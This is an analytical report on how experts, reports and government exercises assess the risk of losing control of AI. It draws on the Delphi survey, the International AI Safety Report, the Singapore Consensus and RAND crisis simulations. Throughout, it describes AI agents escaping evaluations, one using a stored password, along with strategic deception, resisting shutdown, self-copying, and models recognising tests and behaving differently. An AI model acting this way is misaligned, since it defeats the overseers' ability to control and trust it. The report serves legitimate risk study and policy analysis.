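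The survey also divides misuse among weapons, disinformation, fraud and part of dangerous capabilities, so merging rows would raise its figure too. A different scheme can make loss of control look dominant. The news report *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ* ("95 scenarios of AI catastrophe") describes a review that put 60 of its 95 scenarios in one group, which covered a single uncontrolled system, several coordinating systems and a gradual handover of decisions. This counts what researchers have written about, not what is likely.

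The division also affected a question about priorities. Each of the 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, and weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. One expert seems to have used all three choices on loss of control, naming misalignment, loss of agency and multi-agent risks. This expert feared that people would come to depend so heavily on millions of agents that they couldn't turn them off. Someone else with the same fear might have chosen only one of the three, so no row shows how many experts shared it.

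News reports interpreted the top row, dangerous capabilities, in opposite ways, and its definition covers both readings. PPC Land wrote that it was "not the Hollywood scenario" of a machine that decides to eliminate its creators. InternetUA's *Як розвиток технологій може вбити людство* (2026), a Ukrainian article on how technology could kill humanity, called it a scenario in the spirit of *The Terminator*.

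### Two ways to rank a risk

The study's headline list of the five most severe risks leaves out misalignment but includes false information, which has a lower chance of catastrophe. This is because the list uses mean severity. As MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains, the levels count from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic, and each counts in proportion to its probability. Two invented risks show the effect:

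| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0% | 10% | 45% | 32% | 13% | 3.48 |
| Risk B | 15% | 20% | 25% | 23% | 17% | 3.07 |

Risk B is more likely to be catastrophic but ranks lower because it is also more likely to do little harm. Loss of control may well be this kind of risk. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mistakenly presented the five risks with the highest means as the five most likely catastrophes.

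Mean severity also gives little extra weight to the worst outcomes. The scale scores catastrophe as 5 and severe harm as 4, but each percentage point of probability adds at least $1 billion to the expected loss for catastrophe and at most $100 million for severe harm. The chance of catastrophe is therefore more useful than mean severity for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

Neither ranking is precise. The five highest means range only from 3.44 to 3.49. The confidence intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap heavily, and all five in the table include 17%. The survey therefore can't reliably rank misalignment as more or less dangerous than any other risk in the table.

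### What counts as a catastrophe

The scale rates a million deaths, a $100 billion loss and a worldwide collapse of democracy as equally bad. The researchers acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. The financial threshold is probably the easiest to reach, and losses can reach it without any single disaster.

A total of $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year. One expert thought that cyberattacks involving AI already cost the world far more than that, so by this expert's estimate a catastrophe was already under way when the survey began. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, that would count as catastrophic even in a future that was good overall. California's law, by contrast, requires the harm to come from a single incident. Axios described the top figure as a one-in-five chance of harm "that could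 kill millions", but some of that probability may come from scenarios in which nobody dies.

It is also unclear what experts compared the harm with. Slattery (2026), one of the researchers, announced the results in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, where the commenter Vasco Grilo asked how much the figures would change if they covered every source of risk, not only AI. He suggested that if they barely changed, AI might just be present in activities that were already dangerous. One of the experts raised a similar doubt about unequal performance between groups, asking whether to count all the harm or only the harm AI adds. This ambiguity affects discrimination and fraud, which also happen without AI, more than misalignment, which requires an AI system.

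### Whose probabilities these are

The percentages are averages of what experts believe, and the researchers say they are not calibrated frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and nobody has checked this for the panel. Its members know about AI risk but have no track record as forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, such specialists gave much higher probabilities of extinction than superforecasters did.

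The researchers call 10% a reference level for comparing risks, but they also argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable", citing American guidelines on dam safety. Engineers can base estimates for a dam on its structure and on a long record of failures, while the panel had nothing comparable for misalignment. A figure of 17% is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it can't support a regulatory threshold the way an engineer's estimate can.

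Some of the experts volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who don't. Of the 211 who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe, and only two were in Africa. Only nine experts said they worked at a frontier AI company. Each expert rated only familiar subjects. Many rated both misalignment and discrimination, but some rated only one of them, so a difference between two risks' ratings may partly reflect who chose to answer.

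The percentages also can't be added together to get an overall chance of catastrophe, because one disaster could belong to several rows. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If every catastrophe also counted as one of dangerous capabilities, the overall chance would be no higher than the 21.5% for that row. The researchers did not ask for an overall probability, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

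The effect of mitigation is also hard to interpret. The experts' average estimates imply that reasonable efforts would cut the chance of a misalignment catastrophe roughly in half. Some experts may have thought misalignment easier to reduce than other risks, but a high starting estimate also leaves more room for reduction, and the study can't separate the two explanations. One expert attributed much of the reduction to slower AI progress and to rules that force laboratories to secure their systems. Others may not have counted a slowdown as a "pragmatic" measure.

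### What the average hides

A mean of 17% could come from a panel in which everyone says 17% and agrees that the risk is moderate. It could also come from a panel in which a quarter say 59% and the rest say 3%, so nobody thinks the risk is moderate.

Some reports treated the averages as counts of people. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported the 21.5% as one in five scientists who think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's own chart page, *AI Priority Risk View*, describes its bars as the percentage who "chose Catastrophic". But experts gave points to levels rather than choosing one, so an expert who gave catastrophe 5 points and one who gave it 60 both contributed to the mean.

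The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no past cases to learn from, such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation. Even so, most expected at least substantial harm from the typical risk. They agreed more about other questions, such as whether AI users and the public are highly exposed to harm, and whether governments and developers of general-purpose AI should do most to prevent it. The researchers formally tested for consensus on those answers but not on the probabilities.

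The comments on misalignment show some of the reasons experts disagree. One expert expected that by 2030 AI agents would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would be enough for a misaligned agent to mount a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems with slightly wrong goals to cause a lot of moderate damage rather than one disaster. A third doubted that any existing AI system could form its own goals. All three answered before agents broke out of evaluations in the summer of 2026.

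The first two experts disagree about the future, and more evidence about AI agents could narrow their disagreement. The third may be using the word "goal" differently. The expert who gave the example of the deleted database answered this kind of objection by saying that an agent pursues a goal whenever it takes a step its user did not want. Misalignment is already common under that definition but may never have happened under the third expert's. Three rounds of comments did not remove this ambiguity, and the researchers now suggest adversarial collaboration for the remaining disagreements.

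## The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus

Contributors to the International AI Safety Report, who numbered more than 100 experts by 2026, have to describe disagreement in prose, whereas the Delphi study showed it as a spread of numbers. The countries at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to support the report in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it since. An interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, appeared in 2024, followed by the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025 and an edition by Bengio and colleagues in February 2026.

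### Who decides on the wording

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the original rules for producing the report. The Chair picks the writers and senior advisers, and has the final say on scope and wording. Governments nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, who comment on drafts. The Chair tries to bring the panel to a consensus and decides alone if that fails. Any panel member who still objects to the near-final draft can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. The writers must explain where experts in the wider field disagree and why, and they may not recommend policies.

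A panel member can therefore object to a sentence but can't block it. The UK government said that bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired its principles, but governments approve that panel's summary for policymakers line by line. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed something in between for a separate United Nations panel, where an advisory council could change the wording if two-thirds of its members approved each amendment. That would spread power more widely, but a large enough group could also weaken a sentence it disliked. Under Bengio's rules no group can do this, so a great deal depends on who the Chair is.

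For the 2026 edition, a team of more than 30 people wrote the chapters, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then reviewed a combined draft, and the writers used their comments "where appropriate". The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bengio had kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but after it was finished he asked them for evidence because they do much of the research.

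The contributors to the 2026 edition disagree about loss of control. Its senior advisers included Stuart Russell; Tom Dietterich, from the 2009 Asilomar panel; Marietje Schaake, who chaired the Bletchley roundtable on harm to society; and Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, one of the edition's writers, have argued that AI is a "normal technology".

Only one panel member put an objection on record in the interim report. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers might take less notice if readers came away thinking the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He also asked for more on AI's effects on society and called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission. The two later editions have no page of differing views, though members may still have disagreed and either accepted a compromise or preferred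 not to object in public. The rules let panel members, but not the report's writers, record differing views.

In January 2025 the panel had nominees from 30 countries, including the United States, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. The 2026 edition lists the same three organisations and 29 countries. It has no nominee from the United States, whose government oversees most of the leading AI companies, though American academics and companies still contributed.

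### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The writers revised their passage on loss of control each time, and a few of the changes are significant.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What loss of control means | Society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some AI agents | "no clear path to regaining control" | Regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" |
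| Existing systems | "no significant loss of control risk" | "insufficient to create any meaningful risk" | "not at levels that would enable loss of control" |
| Range of expert opinion | Implausible, likely, or "low-likelihood" but severe | Implausible, likely, or "modest-likelihood" but severe | Implausible, or "sufficiently likely" to merit attention |
| What it would take | A mix of social and technical factors | Two requirements | Three conditions |

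Every edition of the International AI Safety Report was reassuring about existing systems, but the 2026 finding was narrower. The 2024 and 2025 editions cited broad agreement among experts that these systems posed no significant or meaningful risk of loss of control. The 2026 edition no longer mentioned agreement on this point. It said that systems showed "early signs" of the relevant abilities, but that these were still too weak for a loss of control.

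The report's description of the range of opinion changed too. Some experts take the risk seriously mainly because of its severity, and the likelihood the report attributes to their view went from "low" to "modest". By 2026 the report had merged this group with the experts who thought loss of control likely, and the newest edition doesn't mention that anyone had called it likely. No edition counts how many experts hold each view, so the move from "low" to "modest" may reflect a real change of opinion or only a change of wording.

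The International AI Safety Report explained the disagreement better in 2026 than in 2024. The 2024 edition said that experts had no agreed method for judging how likely loss of control was. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues identified what experts disagreed about: what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them.

The January 2025 and February 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report both say, in the same words, that the challenge for policymakers is to prepare for a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing remain "unusually ambiguous". Officials who prepare for floods, by contrast, know what a flood is and roughly how often one comes. If policymakers act early on loss of control, they may waste money on the wrong measures, and if they wait for proof, they may be too late. Bengio argued in 2025 that waiting would be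 most dangerous if AI improved extremely fast and if misaligned systems commonly appeared well behaved. People who doubt either condition have less reason to act early.

A report that takes a long time to draft can be out of date when it is published. The writers finished the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much stronger than earlier results, so Bengio added a note asking readers to keep in mind that AI had advanced since the report was written.

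### Three conditions for losing control

Bengio and colleagues give three conditions that would allow a loss of control:

- **Capabilities:** AI systems can do the things needed to undermine human control.
- **Propensity:** they tend to use those capabilities in ways that lead to a loss of control.
- **Deployment environment:** people put them where they have, or can gain, the access and opportunity to do harm.

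The 2025 edition listed only the first two as requirements and mentioned the environment as something that affects how much capability a system would need. Making the environment a separate condition is useful because it is the one people can control most directly. In the invented incident, the retailer's agent could escape because it found a stored password. Without the password, an equally capable agent with the same tendencies would probably have stayed. Companies also have reasons to grant more access than is safe, since restrictions cost money and competitors may not impose them.

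In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report judged that the first condition did not hold. Researchers had seen simple forms of deception, evasion of oversight and self-copying in laboratories, but the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Agents also lost track of long tasks. They could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. To cause a loss of control, a system would have to combine several such abilities in sequence, over a long period, in the real world.

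The report acknowledged that experts don't agree on what level of ability would be enough. This doesn't undermine its finding, because we can know that a six-year-old is too young to drive without knowing exactly what age is old enough. But the argument gets weaker as systems improve, because experts who disagree about the threshold will eventually disagree about whether a system has crossed it.

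That point may have come within months. AI agents broke out of an evaluation that summer, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body that Bengio co-chairs, then examined the risk. Its paper *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together in a real system. The paper defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. That definition does not require recovery to be extremely costly, so the conclusion is compatible with the February finding. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control either.

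Evidence about propensity is harder to interpret. Bengio's 2025 edition carefully discusses mathematical results that make instrumental convergence more precise. In the mathematical models behind these results, most of the ways a sufficiently capable, goal-directed system could generalise from its training would lead it to seek power or undermine control. But some of the most important models assume that every way of generalising is equally likely. Suppose there are 1,000 possibilities, of which 900 lead to resistance and 100 are harmless. If all are equally likely, the chance of resistance is 90%. If training makes each harmless possibility 81 times as likely as each of the others, the chance falls to 10%. The results show why developers can't leave a system's goals to luck, but not how much their efforts to shape those goals reduce the risk.

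### Singapore's research agenda

Scientists met in Singapore in April 2025, and again on 18 and 19 May 2026, to agree on what AI safety researchers should study. The first meeting led to the report by Song, Xue and colleagues, and the second to a July update by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). A 14-member steering committee and the other participants commented over several rounds on a draft that drew largely on the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

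Participants did not have to agree on how likely loss of control is. The 2026 text divides the subject into capabilities and propensities, and proposes that researchers measure each. The same division helps separate some of the arguments from the Munk Debate. Mitchell's doubts about whether AI would become autonomous concern capabilities, while LeCun's claim that machines have no drive to dominate concerns propensities. Evidence against one need not count against the other.

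Researchers could measure a model's capability to copy itself by instructing it to do so in a closed test environment and seeing whether it succeeds. They could measure its propensity by giving it ordinary work and counting how often it tries to copy itself unprompted. If it never tries in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate is probably below 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 attempts per million runs, and a popular agent may run far more often than that.

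The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that some leading models now recognise tests and change their behaviour. For this reason, one outside tester concluded that its evaluations of a model could not give reliable evidence of alignment. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues add that tests usually reveal only a lower limit on the harm a model could do, because worse behaviour may appear later. Their priorities therefore include tests that still work on a model that can recognise them, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems.

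The Singapore Consensus calls the assessment of loss-of-control risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It repeats the International AI Safety Report's finding that current AI capabilities are insufficient to cause loss of control. It also includes two routes to losing control that don't depend on a system turning against its developers. Someone might deliberately release a highly autonomous agent, or AI systems might gradually acquire so much economic, cultural and political influence that people no longer run their own institutions. Laboratory tests of a single model are unlikely to reveal much about the second route.

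The participants could agree partly because much safety research is an "area of mutual interest", as the text calls it. Boeing and Airbus compete to sell aircraft but share safety information, since a crash involving either company's aircraft makes people nervous about flying in general. Similarly, an AI company that shares a test for dangerous behaviour may give away little competitive advantage while helping to protect the whole industry.

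Another reason is that people can support a research agenda without committing to a forecast, so it can attract both sceptics and worried experts, as the Puerto Rico letter did. The 2023 forecasting experiment suggests that they may still disagree after the research is done. The Singapore Consensus includes a partial remedy, defining clear red lines for capabilities and propensities that undermine control. If both sides said beforehand what a given result would mean, they would find it harder to explain the result away.

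### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety produced firmer language. At these small meetings, which began in England in October 2023, senior scientists from China and Western countries discuss extreme risks and sign a joint statement. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking undue power, or misleading its regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. In Venice that September, they warned that loss of human control, or malicious use, could be catastrophic for all of humanity. Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have signed statements from the series and are also on the Singapore steering committee.

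Agreement probably came more easily there because the organisers invited people who were willing to discuss extreme risks, and anyone who rejected a statement could decline to sign it. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, has to describe the opinions of people who think the scenario implausible, including some of its own contributors.

The statements were also easier to sign. People can agree that loss of control "could" be catastrophic without agreeing on how probable it is. A red line is even easier to accept, because someone can believe that no AI system should copy itself without permission while doubting that any system ever will.

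The dispute about loss of control has never been mainly between countries. Experts disagree about forecasts and causes, and a computer scientist in Beijing may share Bengio's views on both. This helps explain why scientists from rival countries agreed when LeCun and Bengio, who shared a prize for their work, did not.

It also helped that participants signed as individuals rather than for their governments. Two months after the Beijing meeting, China stayed out of the Seoul ministers' agreement, which covered several of the same behaviours. The dialogues are good evidence that some scientists outside the West also worry about losing control of AI. They don't show how common that worry is among scientists in China or the West, and they can't commit a government to anything.

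### How good is the evidence?

In October 2026 Risto Uuk and five colleagues published a review of the experiments behind these texts, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They took eight properties that writers on loss of control consider important and found 19 studies that tested for at least one of them. Some studies covered several properties, which made 25 assessments. Uuk and two of the others rated each one separately on three questions and settled differences by majority vote:

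- **Construct validity:** does the test measure the property it is supposed to measure? A model that makes a false statement may be following a strategy, or only repeating a pattern from its training.
- **Content validity:** does the test cover the whole property or only a small part of it?
- **External validity:** would the result hold outside the laboratory?

Each of the three ratings could be "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made the evidence "speculative". Otherwise, if most of the ratings were "reasonable", the evidence made the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study had found against it. If most were "proceed with caution", the label was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

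The reviewers then combined the labels for each property. They kept a strong label only if no study supported the opposite direction, not counting studies already classed as speculative. They kept a weak label if most studies supported its direction, and classed the property as speculative if the studies were split roughly evenly.

| Property | For | Against | Speculative | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
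| Acting autonomously towards goals | 2 | 0 | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself | 1 | 1 | 0 | Speculative |
| Learning the wrong goal from training | 1 | 0 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Exploiting loopholes in how it is scored | 2 | 0 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | 2 | 0 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Knowing about itself and its situation | 2 | 3 | 1 | Weakly implausible |
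| Strategic deception | 4 | 1 | 2 | Weakly plausible |

None of the 25 assessments received a "reasonable" rating for external validity, and only one did for content validity. That one came from a study in which models failed tests of situational awareness, meaning knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. It was also the only study to receive a strong label, "highly implausible".

This result seems to contradict the 2026 safety report, in which Bengio and colleagues write that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. The reviewers searched for studies only until August 2025, so they may have missed abilities that newer models have. They also wanted evidence that a model knows about itself, which recognising a public test may not provide, because the model may just have memorised the test. Stricter scoring would also have changed their verdict on situational awareness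 to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible".

The labels don't show how much evidence there is. Strategic deception has seven assessments and learning the wrong goal has one, but both get the same label. More studies of middling quality could never raise either to "highly plausible", even if a hundred independent teams found the same thing. "Speculative" also covers two situations. Self-copying is labelled speculative only because its two studies disagreed, though both had reasonable construct validity.

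### Why weak evidence does not mean low risk

Uuk and colleagues sum up the evidence by calling loss of control "weakly plausible". They use "plausible" to describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not to suggest a low probability. A test in an artificial setting is weak evidence either way about whether models would deceive people in ordinary use.

Some of the weakness may be permanent, because the most convincing way to find out whether a dangerous system would escape is to give it a real opportunity, which no responsible researcher would do. The studies also covered only systems available up to mid-2025, and several of the abilities they measured were improving. The theoretical argument from instrumental convergence concerns more capable systems than these, so the review can't refute it.

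If researchers would find weak evidence whether or not the danger is real, finding it shouldn't change anybody's mind much. Suppose someone puts the chance of serious danger at 20%, and expects weak evidence with 90% probability if the danger is real and 95% if it isn't. Learning that the evidence is weak lowers their estimate only to about 19%. The same reasoning should trouble people who are already worried, because it means these experiments do little to support their fear.

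The reviewers did not combine the eight properties into an overall probability, because nobody knows how the properties relate to one another. If all eight were necessary and each was 50% likely, the chance of having them all would be 0.4% if they were independent and 50% if they always occurred together. The reviewers also left out passive loss of control.

They recommend that governments invest in better tests, and that regulators neither dismiss the risk nor take resources from risks with stronger evidence. They also recommend that regulators expect less evidence for loss of control than for risks with simpler causes. This could be reasonable if good evidence is impossible to collect safely, but a lower standard needs a limit, or any frightening story that nobody can test would meet it. The reviewers acknowledge that a society can't prepare for every risk it can imagine.

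### Do the texts lean towards their organisers' concerns?

A critic could object that these documents reflect the worries of their organisers. Bengio, one of the best-known people warning about loss of control, chairs the safety report, chooses its writers and decides its scope. Britain's AI Security Institute, which provides much of the report's secretariat, dropped bias as a subject but kept loss of control. The 2026 edition of the report did the same, although Seoighe had asked in 2024 for more on human rights.

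The documents are also less independent of one another than they look. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark sit on the Singapore steering committee, and two of the lead writers in Singapore, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, had senior or writing roles on the safety report. The evidence review found many of its studies through the safety report. Two of its three raters, Uuk and Santeri Koivula, work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so they could outvote the third. The agreement among these texts that loss of control is a serious subject is therefore closer to one group's judgement than to several separate ones.

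The texts' own conclusions are the best reply to the charge of alarmism. They say three times that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities, and they rate no property above "weakly plausible", which people trying to cause alarm would be unlikely to write. The evidence review probably included too many striking results, because the reviewers gave priority to influential studies, but it still reached a cautious verdict. Bengio also wrote that the British government had agreed to the scientists' complete independence. As for bias, the 2026 report says it narrowed its scope after extensive consultation, to focus on a highly uncertain area and to complement the UN panel's work.

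Bengio is bolder when he writes alone. In September 2026, *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026) described recent cybersecurity incidents as a "real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". Some of the difference from the February text must come from the incidents, which happened in between, but the difference is also consistent with his co-writers and reviewers restraining him.

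The reply defends the findings better than the choice of subjects. Even if a chapter on loss of control is entirely fair, including it without a chapter on bias still influences what governments worry about. Every edition so far has had the same Chair. If a sceptic such as Narayanan chaired one and chose the writers, readers could see how much of the text depends on the Chair.

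## The RAND crisis exercise with US officials

In 2025, the American policy research organisation RAND asked 50 people to decide what to do during a loss of control of AI, a decision the experts who wrote the joint reports never had to make. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the two-hour exercise, whose scenario was a cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controlled.

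Players acted as members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and 11 of those took part in the fourth run. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, who made up all but one of the players in the third run. Smith and colleagues don't separate the officials' views from the analysts', so the results are only partial evidence of how a government would react.

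### A cyberattack with no known culprit

The players first learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States. It had hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power supplies. Intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world, but nobody knew who was responsible.

All four groups discussed who the attacker might be, because their advice depended on it.

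| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act first to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading | Necessary partner |

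The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. If the players blamed China for something a rogue AI agent had done, they might start a war with the country whose help they most needed.

Players therefore looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive action. But acting at once in case another attack is coming could mean acting before they know who attacked.

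### After the players learned that no state was responsible

The scenario then moved forward a week. The players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

All four groups now called for international cooperation, including with China, which they had just been discussing as a possible enemy. They wanted to shut down infected systems, restore essential services from backups and counterattack the agents, though they weren't sure how. They still worried about hostile states and wanted ways to deter them from taking advantage of the crisis.

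Two groups discussed what to ask of the public, and neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians could help, perhaps even by destroying machines that had become dangerous. Others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far, so they stressed preparation. But the organisers had decided how far the agents would spread, so this judgement reflects the scenario, not how hard a real incident would be to stop.

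### What the players found missing

Players could not say which infrastructure was most at risk, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors. They doubted that the government could shut down selected systems without shutting down everything, especially since private companies own most of them and foreign companies made some. The government also could not quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, because most people with that expertise work for AI companies. Players also wanted to be able to trace an agent to its owner and find out whether its release was an accident, which was still useful to know after they had ruled out a state.

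One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so even a good plan might fail because officials couldn't reach each other. Every group wanted a private channel to China set up before any crisis.

Some of these wishes are RAND's interpretation, because notetakers recorded needs that the players' discussion implied as well as those the players stated. The organisers had also supplied possible courses of action, which may have influenced what the players asked for.

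The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a similar simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played US agencies and foreign governments, and received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Later they saw signs of foreign interference and heard that China might have developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such a situation, and that it seemed impossible to write one that covered every threat.

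The Institute for Security and Technology ran another exercise that June. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the institute's staff, says the two exercises showed that monitoring and response "lag well behind the actual capabilities" of current and near-future models. That claim is too strong, because an invented incident can't show what real models can do.

### From "how likely is this?" to "whom do we call?"

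Because RAND's exercise started with an emergency already under way, its players did not have to judge how likely a catastrophe was, unlike forecasters and survey panels. They needed to know who was responsible and whom to call, which gave sceptics and worried experts something to work on together.

In a real crisis, officials who disagree about how likely AI is to escape control would also disagree about who is behind an attack. Suppose two officials both think there is a 60% chance that China is responsible. One gives terrorists 39% and a rogue AI agent 1%, while the other gives them 20% each. They then learn that the attack has damaged Chinese systems just as badly, and agree that this is ten times as likely if an AI agent is responsible as if people are. The chance of a rogue agent rises from 1% to about 9% for the first official, and from 20% to about 71% for the second. Only the second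 would now call Beijing for help, even though they agree on the evidence. In the exercise, RAND's organisers settled such arguments by telling participants who was responsible.

Questions of definition can resurface in the same way. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on another exercise in the series, in which China announced a crash programme to build AGI and an American company said it already had AGI. Players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what each of them meant by "AGI".

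The question of whom to call now has a partial answer. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the US and Chinese governments' late-September announcements of a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. (The White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.) EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reports that on 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as a plan.

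A channel would not solve the attribution problem by itself. In RAND's scenario, Chinese officials would presumably deny launching the attack whether China or a rogue agent was responsible, so a denial would help only if the Americans had some reason to believe it. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe mistrust between the two countries as an obstacle. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to establish a habit of talking before an emergency.

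China has begun to consider the same kind of incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the 2025 update of a Chinese AI safety framework added "prevent loss of control" as a principle. China's law already divides emergency responses into prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery.

### Two approaches to emergency planning

Three months before the exercise report, RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025). They concentrate on how people would find out that control was failing and when they should raise the alarm. They found no agreement on which warning signs matter and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Governments also rely heavily on developers' own tests, and models may behave differently when tested. Somani and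 colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, clear procedures for raising the alarm, regular exercises and protection for whistleblowers, and suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting.

Others have since tried to define the missing threshold. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria for deciding when other countries need to be involved. The aim is to give warning while there is still time to contain the harm.

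Gruetzemacher starts later, when a system is already out of control. Where recovery is extremely costly but still possible, he distinguishes two kinds of incident that call for different responses:

- **Adversarial:** a system works against the people trying to stop it. Officials respond in deliberate steps of increasing severity, and keep each measure in place until they have checked that the threat is gone.
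- **Accidental:** control fails without any system intending it, for instance because many agents interact too fast for people to supervise. Automatic "circuit breakers" interrupt the process, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too quickly.

Gruetzemacher also counts gradual dependence on AI, a form of passive loss of control, as accidental. A circuit breaker seems badly suited to this problem. Halting trading for an hour gives traders time to think, but an hour without AI wouldn't restore skills that hospital staff had lost over ten years.

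To prevent incidents in which regaining control would be impossible, he argues for making infrastructure harder for an AI system to take over. Such an incident might then be only extremely costly to recover from. He considers this politically easier than pausing AI development. The distinction between costly and impossible recovery is useful for deciding what to build in advance, but less useful in a crisis, when officials may not know which kind of incident they face. The RAND players thought their incident might be nearly impossible to deal with, and still looked for ways to fight back.

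The two approaches differ most over detection. Somani and colleagues make it central, whereas Gruetzemacher leaves it out and argues that a response should work even when detection is poor. His argument is plausible for automatic circuit breakers, which, like the no-regret measures, don't depend on knowing who is responsible. It is less plausible for his adversarial measures, because officials would have to know that they were fighting an AI system, and RAND's players didn't know that for the first half of the exercise.

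### Does an exercise assume what is in dispute?

A sceptic can object that the exercise assumes almost everything that worried experts need to prove, including that AI agents can escape, spread worldwide and resist removal. Smith and colleagues write that they "chose to lean into the risk of the loss of control", although it was unclear what form the risk might take. They set the scenario in late 2025 and early 2026, and told players to assume that technology had not changed much except as described in the scenario. Yet in February 2026 the International AI Safety Report found that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control.

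An exercise also makes its assumptions vivid, so players who have spent two hours responding to an attack that kills 26 people may come to think such an attack is more probable, even though they have learned nothing about its probability. RAND could have checked for this by asking players to estimate the probability before and after the exercise, but Smith and colleagues report no such estimates.

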